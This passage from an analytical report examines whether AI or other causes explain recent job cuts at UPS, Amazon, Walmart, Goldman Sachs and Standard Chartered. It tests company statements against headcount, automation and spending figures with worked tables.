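UPS added automated sorting to 57 buildings in 2025, according to FreightWaves. It ultimately wants about 400 partly or fully automated buildings, and it plans to merge or close 200 sorting sites over five years, Ivanova reported. Dykes said the older sites have "a lot of labor required to run those facilities", while the automated buildings that take in their parcels are quicker. He tied the $3 billion savings target, including the 30,000 job cuts, to the reduction in Amazon parcels, and he also said the remaining work needs fewer people once it moves to the automated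 buildings.

UPS has also been putting radio tags on parcels. A reader inside the van detects the tags, so nobody has to scan the labels by hand, and the system can detect a parcel on the wrong van. By the end of 2025, UPS had fitted readers in all its US delivery vans and introduced the tags at 5,500 UPS Store locations.

All of this equipment is conventional automation and can work without AI. Machine learning is most likely to be found in robots that unload trailers, because they have to pick boxes out of a jumbled stack. In April 2025 UPS was still looking into robots for loading, unloading and labelling. UPS doesn't break its savings down by technology, so AI's share is unknown.

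Were the machines taking over parcels quickly enough to explain the job cuts? UPS moved 63% of its volume through automated processes in the last quarter of 2024, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), and FreightWaves puts the share at 66.5% a year later. Over the same year, average daily US volume fell by 10.6%. Assuming that the two shares measure the same thing, the change looks like this for every 100 parcels that UPS carried in late 2024:

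| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Through automated buildings | 63 | 59 |
| Through conventional buildings | 37 | 30 |
| All parcels | 100 | 89 |

Automated buildings handled about 6% fewer parcels. Their share of the total rose only because volume at conventional buildings fell 19%. If sorting machines had been the main cause of the cuts, they should have handled more parcels.

For 2026, UPS aimed to raise the automated share to about 68%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points after 3.5 points the year before. Yet it planned to cut nearly as many operational jobs as in 2025. The cuts followed the loss of Amazon volume, a million parcels a day in each year, much more closely than they followed the growth in automation.

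Automation still played a part. UPS could close 93 buildings without hurting service partly because it had efficient buildings to handle the remaining parcels. Before the 2025 holidays, Tomé said UPS would rely less on seasonal staff and rent fewer trailers, vehicles and aircraft, and that "much of this efficiency is powered by automation". If the 15,000 seasonal positions in FreightWaves' count came from that change, they are the part of the 48,000 with the clearest link to automation, although Tomé also expected a smaller holiday peak because of Amazon.

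### How UPS came to be on the AI lists

The link to AI dates from an earlier round of cuts in early 2024, when UPS announced the largest layoffs in its history and Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make them possible. Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, repeats her example of how machine learning let salespeople put together proposals without consulting the company's pricing experts.

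A UPS spokesperson then said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives on the earnings call had not explicitly connected it with the layoffs. Constantz treats this as a common pattern in which companies show investors that AI lets them do more with less, then avoid publicly linking it to lost jobs.

If UPS shrank its pricing desk as a result, Tomé's example is a small case of AI replacing people's tasks. But it concerns one specialised office team, and nobody outside UPS can tell how many pricing experts left because of it. It is not evidence that AI removed tens of thousands of warehouse and driving jobs two years later.

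The UPS cuts of 2025 and 2026 fit the wider category of AI-linked cuts better than the narrower one of AI-cited cuts. UPS attributed its restructuring to inflation, changing consumer habits, the end of the pandemic boom, and customers who moved their parcels elsewhere during the 2023 union negotiations, and it did not list AI as a cause.

There is more reason to suspect AI's involvement in the management cuts than in the operational cuts. UPS had nearly 78,000 people in management at the end of 2024, CP24 reported, so a cut of 14,000 is 18% of them. The 34,000 operational cuts are about 8% of the other employees. Losing Amazon parcels explains some of the management cuts, since closed buildings need no supervisors, but it doesn't obviously explain why UPS cut about twice as large a share of its managers as of its other employees.

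UPS attributes its management cuts to a programme called Fit to Serve, which it finished in 2025, and says the aim was a smaller organisation that responds faster to the market. A second programme, Transformation 2.0, removed layers of management while investing in technology to replace older systems. Office software, possibly including AI, could have taken over some of the managers' work. If AI replaced anyone at UPS in these two years, management is the most likely place, but the company has published too little to show it. Fit to Serve began before 2025, so some of the 14,000 may have left before then, which would narrow the gap between managers and other staff.

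### The Teamsters' objections

The Teamsters union, which represents about 350,000 UPS workers, made much the same distinction between office and warehouse jobs when it responded to the April 2025 plan. In that plan, Tomé told investors that more automation would "lessen our dependency on labor". The union's president, Sean O'Brien, said it would not stand in the way if UPS wanted to keep shrinking corporate management, but that the company would be in for "a hell of a fight" if it broke its contract or went after Teamsters jobs.

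In his statement, O'Brien defends jobs and the contract the union won in 2023, but takes no position on particular machines. This leaves UPS room to cut jobs by not refilling part-time posts when workers leave. It wouldn't have to dismiss any union members, though the union would still shrink. High turnover among part-timers would make these cuts fast.

Buyouts are harder for UPS to carry out quietly because they remove full-time drivers. The Teamsters vigorously opposed the 2025 offer and called it insufficient, FreightWaves reported. If the estimate of $87,500 per person for the 2025 offer is roughly right, the 2026 offer was far more generous.

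### Where UPS stood in the third quarter of 2026

By the end of June 2026, UPS had finished reducing the number of parcels it carried for Amazon. The reduction and the related reorganisation had saved about $4.5 billion over 18 months, according to Fortune (2026).

Between July and September 2026, UPS carried an average of 15.62 million parcels a day in the United States, down 3.3% from a year earlier, according to Pham's *United Parcel Service (UPS) Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). But revenue per parcel rose 6.1%, which lifted US revenue by 4.5% to $14.9 billion, as Post & Parcel's *UPS Q3 reveals "premium growth and greater network efficiency"* (2026) shows.

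Pham takes the falling volume as a sign of weakness that the Amazon cut no longer fully explains, since UPS completed the cut in the second quarter. But the decline is measured against the summer of 2025, when UPS still carried the Amazon parcels it gave up in early 2026. If UPS has since given up about a million of those parcels a day and its total daily volume fell by only 530,000, other customers must have sent roughly 470,000 more a day. Dykes's figures fit that increase better than they fit Pham's reading. He told Estrada (2026), in *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter*, that volume grew 3.7% from small and midsize businesses and about 1% from large companies.

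Automation doesn't appear to have made parcels cheap for UPS to handle. On the company's adjusted measure, the cost of each US parcel rose 5.5% to $13.32. At its daily volume, UPS spent about 2% more per day to carry 3.3% fewer parcels. Wages, fuel and a shift toward heavier shipments can all raise the cost per parcel, so automation may well have kept it from rising further. Still, the profit margin widened because prices rose faster than costs.

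UPS's progress on cutting the 30,000 positions is easier to track through savings than through headcount. The company had saved about $1.8 billion by the end of September, including $600 million in the third quarter. To reach its target of nearly $3 billion, it would have to save about twice as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and it told investors that it was on track. UPS reported about 460,000 employees in July, and Yamanouchi repeated that figure in October, so it is probably a round number from the end of 2025.

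The drop in Amazon parcels explains the job cuts of 2025 and 2026 well, but UPS now has no more of that volume to shed under the plan, and its other business is growing. If it announces another large round of cuts for 2027, automation will be a much more likely cause, and the share of parcels going through automated buildings will be worth checking again.

In the meantime, UPS set out to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the holidays, at least 40,000 of them over two days in early November. It expected daily US volume to rise by about 25%, or 4 million parcels, in the fourth quarter. That is one seasonal worker for every 40 extra parcels a day, in a network that Tomé called the most automated in the company's history.

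## Retail: Amazon's office cuts and Walmart's flat headcount

Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, after its chief executive had told staff to expect AI to shrink the office workforce. Walmart said it would keep its headcount at about 2.1 million for three years while its business grew, so its plan would mainly affect jobs it would otherwise have created, rather than existing jobs as at Amazon.

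Neither company aimed its cuts at the bulk of its workforce, the people who pack orders in Amazon's warehouses and staff Walmart's stores.

### The reasons Amazon gave

In a June 2025 memo that Amazon published on its website, Andy Jassy wrote that the company would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in others. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years". He did not name any departments. The memo was mostly about Amazon's AI products, and he listed some systems already in use, including a rebuilt customer-service chatbot, demand forecasting and software that helps to write product pages. Amazon had finished or started more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually build.

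Four months later Beth Galetti announced the first 14,000 cuts in a memo that Amazon made public. She presented them as continuing a campaign Jassy had begun in 2024 to remove layers of management, and she wrote of "shifting resources" to the company's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. AI lets companies innovate much faster, she argued, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up.

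Galetti also described the 14,000 as the "overall reduction" after cuts in some areas and hiring in others. This appears to be a net figure, so more than 14,000 people may have lost their roles.

The press linked the layoffs to AI more firmly than she did. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) mentioned Jassy's June warning in its first sentence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the layoffs an early look at AI's possible effects on workforces, though it also reported that Amazon was making up for over-hiring during the pandemic.

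Two days after the announcement, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. According to the transcript of Amazon's (2025) investor call, Jassy replied that the cuts weren't really driven by money, or by AI, "not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture, saying that a company that grows quickly ends up with more people and more layers of management, and the staff who do the actual work lose the power to make quick decisions. He did not answer Mahaney's question about future headcount.

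Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took this to mean a mismatched cultural fit and nothing else. That seems wrong on both counts, because Jassy was complaining about layers, not about staff who failed to fit in, and his words "not right now, at least" plainly leave room for AI-driven cuts later.

In January, Amazon (2026) published another memo from Galetti, which announced 16,000 job cuts and didn't mention AI. She wrote that many teams had finished reorganising in October and others had only now done so, so the January cuts were the second half of the same project. She expected staff to ask whether Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months, and told them, "That's not our plan."

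Amazon's managers spoke most plainly about AI replacing work in June, months before the first large round of cuts, and had stopped mentioning it by the time of the largest. They may have been telling the truth throughout, cutting management layers first and expecting the AI savings to follow in a few years. Or they may have been cutting jobs in anticipation of AI and used "culture" as a less alarming explanation. In her October memo, Galetti told staff to expect more "efficiency gains" in 2026, the phrase Jassy had used in June for what AI would bring, which gives some support to the second explanation.

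The October cut can just about count as AI-cited because Galetti offered AI as part of the case for a leaner company. The company's own statements don't support describing the January cut that way. A claim of task replacement would need to match an AI system to a team that was losing jobs, and Galetti did not do this in either memo.

However, Jassy hasn't withdrawn his forecast. Business Chief's *Andy Jassy on 'Working Through' the AI Jobs Transition* covers an interview he gave to CNBC after the payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs in an AI-driven restructuring. Jassy said he hadn't yet digested the news but thought such changes might become more common.

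### Can layers account for 30,000 jobs?

A rough calculation helps test the culture explanation. If Amazon had 350,000 corporate employees and one manager for every six other people, it would have had 50,000 managers and 300,000 others. The ratio is invented, but it is ordinary for an office.

If all 14,000 people cut in October had been managers, 36,000 managers would remain, each with about eight people. That would be a drastic but believable reorganisation, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the October round did mostly affect middle managers. If all 30,000 people cut across the two rounds had been managers, only 20,000 would remain, each with 15 people, which is more than managers have in most offices. Unless Amazon started with far more than 50,000 managers, the two rounds together must have removed many people who managed nobody.

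Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) reports that the January cuts also included jobs in retail, devices and artificial general intelligence, the group working on Amazon's most ambitious AI. Cutting jobs in an AI team is hard to explain as AI replacing office work. It looks more like management choosing between projects, which is closer to what Galetti meant by moving resources to the biggest bets.

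Over-hiring during the pandemic is a plausible cause of Amazon's office cuts, but the usual evidence for it, the growth in total staff, is weak. Amazon's workforce nearly doubled, from 798,000 in December 2019 to about 1.55 million in 2025, but most of those people work in warehouses, and the totals don't show how many office staff the company added.

### The smaller rounds of late 2026

Amazon made further cuts in two rounds in October 2026. On 7 October it confirmed that it had cut a small number of jobs, mostly in Stores, the division that runs its main shopping site. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) put the number at fewer than 1,000, citing a person familiar with the matter, and said the cuts included employees in the United States, India and Britain. They came during one of Amazon's big sales events.

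The second round came late that month, and Miller reported that it affected hundreds of jobs. Human Resources Director reports that Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, shortly after launching new Kindle e-readers and tablets. On 1 December Amazon confirmed another round, which affected books, Kindle, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies. Reuters' source again put the number below 1,000, while EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) notes a separate report of a few hundred. Amazon has not published an exact figure for any of the late-2026 rounds.

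The table compares each round with a corporate workforce of 350,000. According to GeekWire, Amazon last gave that figure in early 2023, and newspapers have repeated it since. If the true figure in 2025 was 300,000, the two large rounds together cut 10% of the office staff, instead of 8.6%.

| Round | Jobs | Teams that reports named | Share of 350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | about 14,000 | logistics, payments, video games, cloud computing | 4.0% |
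| 28 January 2026 | about 16,000 | retail, devices, artificial general intelligence | 4.6% |
| 7 October 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | customer service, seller support, retail engineering | under 0.3% |
| Late October 2026 | about 250 | devices and services | 0.1% |
| 1 December 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | under 0.3% |

The last three rounds, all within eight weeks, total fewer than 2,250 jobs, and Reuters mentions other small reductions earlier in the year. So far Galetti's promise has held in the narrow sense that no cuts on the scale of January's have followed, though that may not reassure staff.

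A spokesperson gave almost the same explanation for the October and December rounds, that the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities", which could describe any reorganisation. EconoTimes notes that Amazon has not said that AI directly caused the December cuts.

The early October round is still the best candidate for task replacement among the five. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) lists customer service, support for independent sellers and retail engineering among the affected teams. Jassy's June 2025 memo described AI tools in the same areas. He wrote that Amazon had rebuilt its customer-service chatbot with generative AI, that nearly half a million sellers were using its AI tools to write listings, and that it was selling software to help developers write code. If the chatbot settles more complaints, staff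 have fewer to handle, and sellers who get usable listings from a tool have less reason to contact support.

That match between departments doesn't show that the tools did the work of the particular people who left. Slow sales may also explain the cuts. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍's account of Amazon's investor call on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that e-commerce sales grew only 2% in the quarter before the cuts, the slowest rate since early 2023. Amazon attributed this to its Prime Day sale falling in an earlier quarter than the year before, but a retail division with slow sales is still an obvious place to look for savings. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many customer and seller queries the software was closing without human help before October, and Amazon hasn't said.

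### Did Amazon cut jobs to pay for AI?

Amazon's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment, far exceeds anything it could save on office staff. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports spending of $128 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $220 billion for 2026, largely for AI data centres but also for robots, chips and satellites. Amazon expects to spend significantly more again in 2027.

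The timing of the cuts fits a budget shift fairly well. On 30 October 2025, two days after announcing the 14,000 cuts, Amazon told investors that capital spending would rise in 2026. It announced the other 16,000 cuts on 28 January. Amazon (2026) published its annual results on 5 February, and that month it set out a plan to spend $200 billion. In July it raised the planned amount by 10%. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon reports results every three months and companies often decide staffing and spending in the same round of budgeting.

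I assume that a corporate job costs Amazon $250,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, since Amazon doesn't publish the figure.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly saving from 30,000 jobs at $250,000 each | $7.5 billion |
| Rise in capital spending from 2025 to 2026 | $92 billion |
| Share of the rise that the saving covers | 8% |
| Jobs needed to cover the whole rise | 368,000 |

Amazon could have dismissed its entire corporate workforce of 350,000 people and still not have covered the increase. Even at a higher cost of $400,000 per job, cutting 30,000 jobs saves $12 billion, or 13% of the rise. The real saving is smaller than this, because Amazon kept hiring elsewhere and had to pay people to leave. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports a $1.8 billion charge for planned job cuts, booked in the quarter before Amazon announced the first round.

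Amazon funded its data centres mostly with money from its operations rather than savings on payroll. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) shows that Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, while its net spending on property and equipment was about $211 billion. That left a *free cash flow* of minus $42.4 billion, meaning that Amazon spent that much more than its operations brought in. A year earlier, free cash flow was plus $14.8 billion. Without the job cuts, the shortfall might have been nearer $50 billion.

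The cuts matter more to reported profit. A company deducts salaries from profit immediately but spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use, which is called *depreciation*. If, for illustration, Amazon depreciates its equipment over six years, the $220 billion of spending in 2026 would add about $37 billion a year to its costs. A payroll saving of $7.5 billion would offset about a fifth of that. Amazon told investors in October 2025 that depreciation on new data centres was affecting the margins of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business.

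Amazon (2026) then reported a record operating margin of 13.9% of sales for the third quarter of 2026. On the same assumption about pay, the job cuts contributed about 0.9 percentage points of that. AWS earned most of the profit, $17.8 billion of $28.1 billion.

A budget shift is therefore a reasonable partial explanation. It fits Galetti's phrase about moving resources and investors' worries about how fast Amazon was spending cash, though it doesn't fit Jassy's statement that the cuts were not really driven by money. But the 30,000 salaries are too small to pay for the data centres, which Amazon would have built anyway.

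### Warehouse robots and the jobs Amazon didn't add

Warehouse robots had little to do with Amazon's office cuts. CRN reports that Amazon recorded the severance charge mainly under technology, sales and marketing, and general administration, which are office costs. Any sizable warehouse layoffs would have appeared elsewhere in the accounts.

Jassy told investors in October 2025 that Amazon had over a million robots in its warehouse network and would invest heavily in more. He said they improved safety, productivity and speed, and would help with "some of the cost pieces", while people would stay at the centre of the network. Many of these machines just move shelves and parcels, but his June memo credited AI with improving stock placement and making the robots more efficient.

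Warehouse automation has slowed hiring at Amazon, but the slowdown is hard to see because the company is still growing. EcommerceBytes reports that total headcount rose 1.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to 1.578 million, while the number of items sold rose 11%. Items sold per employee therefore rose by about 9%. If headcount had grown as fast as the number of items sold, Amazon would have employed about 1.72 million people, or 144,000 more than it did.

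The 144,000 figure is an upper limit, and probably a high one. It is based on the assumption that Amazon needs more office staff, such as programmers and lawyers, whenever it sells more goods. Independent sellers accounted for 62% of the items, and some of them pack and post their own orders. The headcount excludes contractors and temporary staff, and therefore most of the van drivers, including any who now carry parcels that UPS gave up. Better routes and fuller shelves also raise output per worker, even without robots.

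Still, even a quarter of that gap would be 36,000 jobs in a single year, more than the two large rounds of office cuts combined. The New York Times, citing internal documents, reported in October 2025 that Amazon's robotics team aimed to avoid more than 160,000 hires in the United States by 2027. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

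### Walmart's three years at 2.1 million

At a workforce conference in September 2025, Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, said that AI would change every job. The company expected its total staff to stay at around 2.1 million for three years while the mix of jobs changed. Donna Morris, its head of human resources, admitted that Walmart didn't yet know what the new mix would be.

Keeping headcount flat is very different from freezing hiring, because shop work has high turnover. If a third of Walmart's staff left in a year, the company would have to hire 700,000 people to replace them. Applicants would still find plenty of vacancies, but the total number of jobs would stop growing with sales.

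Walmart had revenue of about $681 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025, or $324,000 for each of its 2.1 million employees. The table shows how much more each worker would have to sell if headcount stayed flat for three years, at different rates of revenue growth. The last column gives the jobs Walmart would add if sales per worker stayed the same.

| Sales growth per year | Rise in sales per worker after three years | Sales per worker | Jobs not added |
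|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | $354,000 | 195,000 |
| 4% | 12% | $365,000 | 262,000 |
| 5% | 16% | $375,000 | 331,000 |

Walmart's revenue grew by 5.1% in that financial year and 4.7% in the next, so the bottom row is the closest match. Part of any such rise comes from higher prices, which need no extra labour. If prices rise 2% a year, annual revenue growth of 5% means about 9% more goods sold per worker after three years, and the number of jobs not added falls to roughly 190,000.

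Walmart was already increasing sales without adding staff before the forecast. It also had about 2.1 million employees in January 2023, when its yearly revenue was $611 billion. Over the next two years revenue rose 11% and headcount stayed the same, so sales per worker grew by more than 5% a year, through some mixture of higher prices, online orders, automated distribution centres and better software. Walmart could meet its September 2025 forecast by continuing at that rate. McMillon may well be right that AI will change every job at Walmart, but three more years at 2.1 million employees wouldn't prove it, because the old trend would produce the same result.

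Evidence of an AI effect would have to come from more detailed figures than Walmart's total headcount. These might show office jobs shrinking while store and delivery jobs grew, or sales per worker rising faster than before. The public total of "about 2.1 million" covers anything from 2.05 to 2.15 million, so Walmart could lose tens of thousands of office jobs without changing it.

Walmart's known office cuts are far smaller than Amazon's. In May 2025 it cut about 1,500 corporate jobs in its global technology group, the teams behind online orders from US stores, and its advertising business. Managers told staff they wanted to remove layers and complexity and make decisions faster. Galetti gave similar reasons at Amazon five months later. Walmart's managers did not blame AI. In May 2026 the company said it would cut or relocate about 1,000 more corporate jobs.

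The two rounds together affected 2,500 jobs, or 0.12% of Walmart's workforce, and neither was aimed at the people who stock shelves and run tills. The second round is hard to compare with the first because it combines eliminated jobs with relocated ones. Someone who refuses to move may end up leaving, which is much like a layoff for that person, but Walmart may then fill the post in the new location. Such a departure is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because the company still wants a person to do the work.

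## Finance: Goldman Sachs, other banks and insurers

Goldman Sachs took a similar approach to Walmart's. In October 2025 it told staff that it would limit headcount growth and cut a small number of roles as it used AI for more of its routine work. A year later it employed 47,500 people, 800 fewer than just before the announcement. That drop of less than 2% is hard to distinguish from the bank's ordinary turnover.

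Other financial firms announced bigger cuts. Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that focuses on Asia, said in May 2026 that it would cut more than 7,000 jobs by 2030, and its chief executive linked the cuts to technology far more bluntly than Amazon's managers had. In November 2026, American insurers announced more job cuts than in any other month on record.

### What Goldman told its staff

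Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, its president, John Waldron, and its finance chief, Denis Coleman, signed the memo of 14 October 2025, according to Deccan Herald. Bloomberg's *Goldman Tells Staff It Will Cut More Jobs as AI Saves Costs* (2025) quotes their plan to "constrain headcount growth through the end of the year" and make a "limited reduction in roles across the firm". A spokesperson, Jennifer Zuccarelli, said Goldman still expected its total headcount to rise that year.

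Those statements are compatible, because a bank can cut roles in operations while hiring more people in, say, asset management.

The October cuts came on top of Goldman's annual round. The bank usually cuts 3% to 5% of its staff after performance reviews, and in 2025 it did so in the second quarter (Reuters, 2025). That round reduced staff by a net 700 positions, according to Private Banker International.

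The memo introduced OneGS 3.0, a programme to rebuild the bank's processes around AI. Solomon told investors that it was "a new, more centralized operating model" and not a turnaround plan, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Makes AI the Centerpiece of Q3 Earnings*. Banking Exchange lists six areas that Goldman considers "ripe for disruption". For each area, the table adds a general description of what bank staff do and where generative AI might help.

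| Area Goldman chose | What staff do | What AI might take over |
|---|---|---|
| Client onboarding and "know your customer" checks | Establish who a new client is and whether the bank may serve it | Reading company documents and flagging gaps |
| Lending | Assess borrowers, write and monitor loan agreements | Extracting figures from accounts, comparing contract terms |
| Regulatory reporting | Compile the figures that supervisors require | Gathering data and tracing errors |
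| Vendor management | Vet outside suppliers and check their bills | Matching invoices with contracts |
| Enterprise risk management | Track losses that could hit the whole bank | Summarising exposures and spotting breached limits |
| Sales enablement | Prepare material for staff who deal with clients | Drafting briefings and pitches |

Goldman describes its approach as "front-to-back". It wants to change how it organises teams, makes decisions and uses data along the whole process. That puts more jobs at risk than giving every onboarding clerk an AI assistant and leaving the rest of the process alone.

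In October 2025, most of this was still a plan. The three executives called the work a "multiyear effort" and wrote that efficiency goals should "reflect the gains that will come" from the technology, Banking Dive reported. The future tense suggests that Goldman was cutting roles in anticipation of those gains. Its third-quarter revenue was $15.18 billion, 20% higher than a year before, so weak business wasn't the cause.

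Two months later Coleman told Fortune (2025), "We don't want to simply add more manual processes to drive growth." He wanted to automate some of that work, which would restrain headcount.

### Goldman's headcount a year later

Private Banker International reported the September 2025 figure below. Butcher reported the September 2026 figure in *Goldman Sachs cut some jobs last week. It's that time of year*. The June figure follows from her report that staff numbers rose by 1,300 over the summer.

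| End of | Goldman employees |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 48,300 |
| June 2026 | 46,200 |
| September 2026 | 47,500 |

Goldman's headcount fell by 1.7% from one September to the next, even though it rose over the summer. Goldman attributed the rise to "the timing of campus hires", meaning graduates who start work in July, so comparing June with September would make the bank seem to be growing quickly.

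Goldman's graduate intake was larger than the rise in its headcount. The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026) reports that the bank was taking on 2,400 to 2,500 interns that year and a similar number of permanent recruits in July. If that many permanent recruits joined and headcount rose by only 1,300, then departures among all other staff exceeded arrivals by 1,100 to 1,200, or about 2.5% of the June workforce, in three months.

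Butcher reasons that Goldman must have cut people that quarter if more than 1,300 graduates joined, but people may instead have resigned or retired without being replaced. Her separate evidence of dismissals comes from several sources, who told her that Goldman had cut jobs in the autumn of 2026, in areas including technology and sales and trading. Unconfirmed reports put the cuts at 5% or more in some teams. The bank did not comment.

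A senior technologist told Butcher that "anyone not involved in cloud" had been vulnerable and that Goldman had trimmed even its AI teams. If that is accurate, the cuts look more like a change in the skills Goldman wants than software taking over technologists' work.

Goldman's routine performance cuts are large enough to explain the whole fall in headcount. Butcher puts them at 3% to 4% of staff, or about 1,700 people at the midpoint. If Goldman refilled only half of those posts, it would lose roughly 850 people in a year without a separate round of AI cuts. AI cuts may also become harder to distinguish from routine ones. An unusual round used to stand out because it came outside the normal season, but Business Insider reported in March 2026 that Goldman was moving to cuts throughout the year.

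AI could still be the reason managers felt able to leave posts empty, and a headcount total doesn't show their reasons.

Higher revenue per employee would not settle the matter either. On Goldman's investor call in October 2026, Coleman said that "over time, we should not have the same degree of headcount-related expenses" as the bank grows. Butcher explains in *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used to be* that Coleman was talking about "platform-connected" businesses, which can add revenue without adding many people. One example is prime services, which lends money and shares to hedge funds.

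Goldman's revenue from equities financing rose 96% in a year, which Coleman attributed mostly to the bank's financial resources and its appetite for risk. Lending a hedge fund twice as much ties up more of the bank's capital but does not double the paperwork. Goldman could therefore have grown with fewer people even if its AI programme had achieved nothing. A better test of the programme would be to compare the number of staff in the six chosen areas with the number of clients they take on or loans they process.

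### Solomon's case that jobs will adapt

Solomon has argued that people greatly overstate AI's effect on employment. On Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in June 2026, he said that Goldman's hiring would "contract a little" over the next three years. He expected the work to change more than the number of jobs.

The headcount figures are consistent with his view so far. If headcount kept falling by 1.7% a year for another three years, Goldman would have about 45,100 people, 2,400 fewer than in September 2026. Ordinary departures could easily account for that drop.

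Even a small contraction in hiring affects applicants, who find fewer openings, much more than employees, who keep their jobs. Most of those applicants will never know that AI played a part. Solomon's bigger worry, according to The News International, was that junior bankers might not learn enough. Juniors have traditionally learned by building financial models and drafting documents, which generative AI can increasingly do. If they only check its output, Goldman may save money now but lack experienced bankers in ten years.

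Solomon also has reason to sound calm because he needs his own staff to adopt the technology. Goldman's economists have been less relaxed, and Lichtenberg reported that they counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo of October 2026 named finance among the industries outside tech where AI's effect on jobs had become more visible.

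### Why banks can shrink without many layoffs

A bank's *back office* is the staff who check, record and process what its bankers and traders sell. At Standard Chartered, about 51,000 of roughly 80,000 employees, or 64%, work in such support functions, according to Outlook Business' *Standard Chartered to Cut Over 7,000 Jobs by 2030 Amid AI Shift*. A retailer needs most of its people in shops and warehouses, so even a large cut in office staff barely changes its total headcount.

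Much back-office work also follows written rules and uses documents. When a company applies to open an account, for example, a clerk collects its registration papers, works out who ultimately owns it, compares the owners' names with sanctions lists, asks for anything missing and writes up the file. Someone then decides whether the bank should accept the client. A colleague can check the results of most of the early steps, so they are easier to automate than, say, persuading a client to buy a company.

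If collecting the information takes four hours and the decision takes one, each file takes five hours of work. If an AI agent collects the information and a person spends an hour checking it, the total falls to two hours, and ten people could do the work of 25. The bank can't safely skip the checking, because it answers to its regulator if it accepts a client that the law forbids. If the agent's errors are hard to find, checking may take more than an hour, which would reduce the saving.

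Because employees leave steadily, a bank can use such savings to reduce headcount without dismissing the people whose work the software now does. A bank that replaces too few of them can usually recruit again, particularly if it attracts as many applicants as Goldman. Coleman told Fortune that more than a million people had applied to Goldman from other employers, and that it could hire far fewer than 1% of them.

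Attrition doesn't necessarily shrink the teams where AI saves the most time, though. If a sanctions specialist resigns while the onboarding clerks stay, the bank has to hire another specialist or retrain a clerk.

### Standard Chartered's target for 2030

Standard Chartered, which has a similar strategy, said at an investor event in Hong Kong on 19 May 2026 that it would cut more than 15% of the roles in its corporate functions by 2030. The Online Citizen's *Standard Chartered targets 15% support role cut by 2030* (2026) reports that the bank was expanding practical uses of automation, advanced analytics and AI in areas including compliance, internal operations and dealing with customers.

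Reuters calculated that this meant more than 7,000 redundancies at Standard Chartered, in a report carried by Aaj TV as *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026). The Miami Herald gives a figure of about 7,800, which is 15% of the 52,000 support staff in Reuters' report. That is 9.5% of the bank's total workforce, which Nation Thailand puts at almost 82,000.

"It's not cost-cutting," Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, told reporters. He said the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with the money it was investing. The phrase provoked a widespread backlash. The next day he told staff in a memo that the media had taken his remarks out of context, according to Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026).

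Winters' wording was unusually offensive but also unusually informative. He described technology as a substitute for certain staff, whereas Jassy spoke of culture and management layers at Amazon. This is therefore clearly an AI-cited cut, although it is also attributed to older kinds of automation. Most of it is also anticipatory, because the deadline is years away.

Winters's claim that the job cuts aren't cost-cutting is harder to accept. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank raised its target for return on tangible equity, which is yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital, at the same time. The return was 11.9% in 2025, and the bank wants about 18% from 2030, when it plans to have finished the cuts. On the same amount of capital, that would require roughly 50% more profit. Winters may have meant that the bank will spend the savings on technology instead of keeping them.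 But replacing staff with software to raise profit is still a way of cutting labour costs, even if the bank has to invest first.

He also distinguished job losses from "job role reductions" and said the bank would retrain some of the affected staff for other work. Reuters' term "redundancies" may therefore overstate how many people will be dismissed. If the deadline is the end of 2030, the bank has about four and a half years to remove 7,800 roles, or about 1,730 a year. The table shows how many departing support staff the bank would have to leave unreplaced at different hypothetical turnover rates.

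| Support staff who leave each year | Number of leavers | Share of their posts left empty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 67% |
| 10% | 5,200 | 33% |
| 15% | 7,800 | 22% |

The target doesn't require mass layoffs, because at 10% turnover the bank could reach it by not refilling one in three of the posts people leave. It might still dismiss people to get there sooner, or because those leaving aren't the ones it wants to lose.

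The plan looks less dramatic than the reaction to it when compared with Goldman's routine cuts. The figures for those cuts are 3% to 5%, the range given by Reuters, of the 48,300 staff Goldman had in September 2025.

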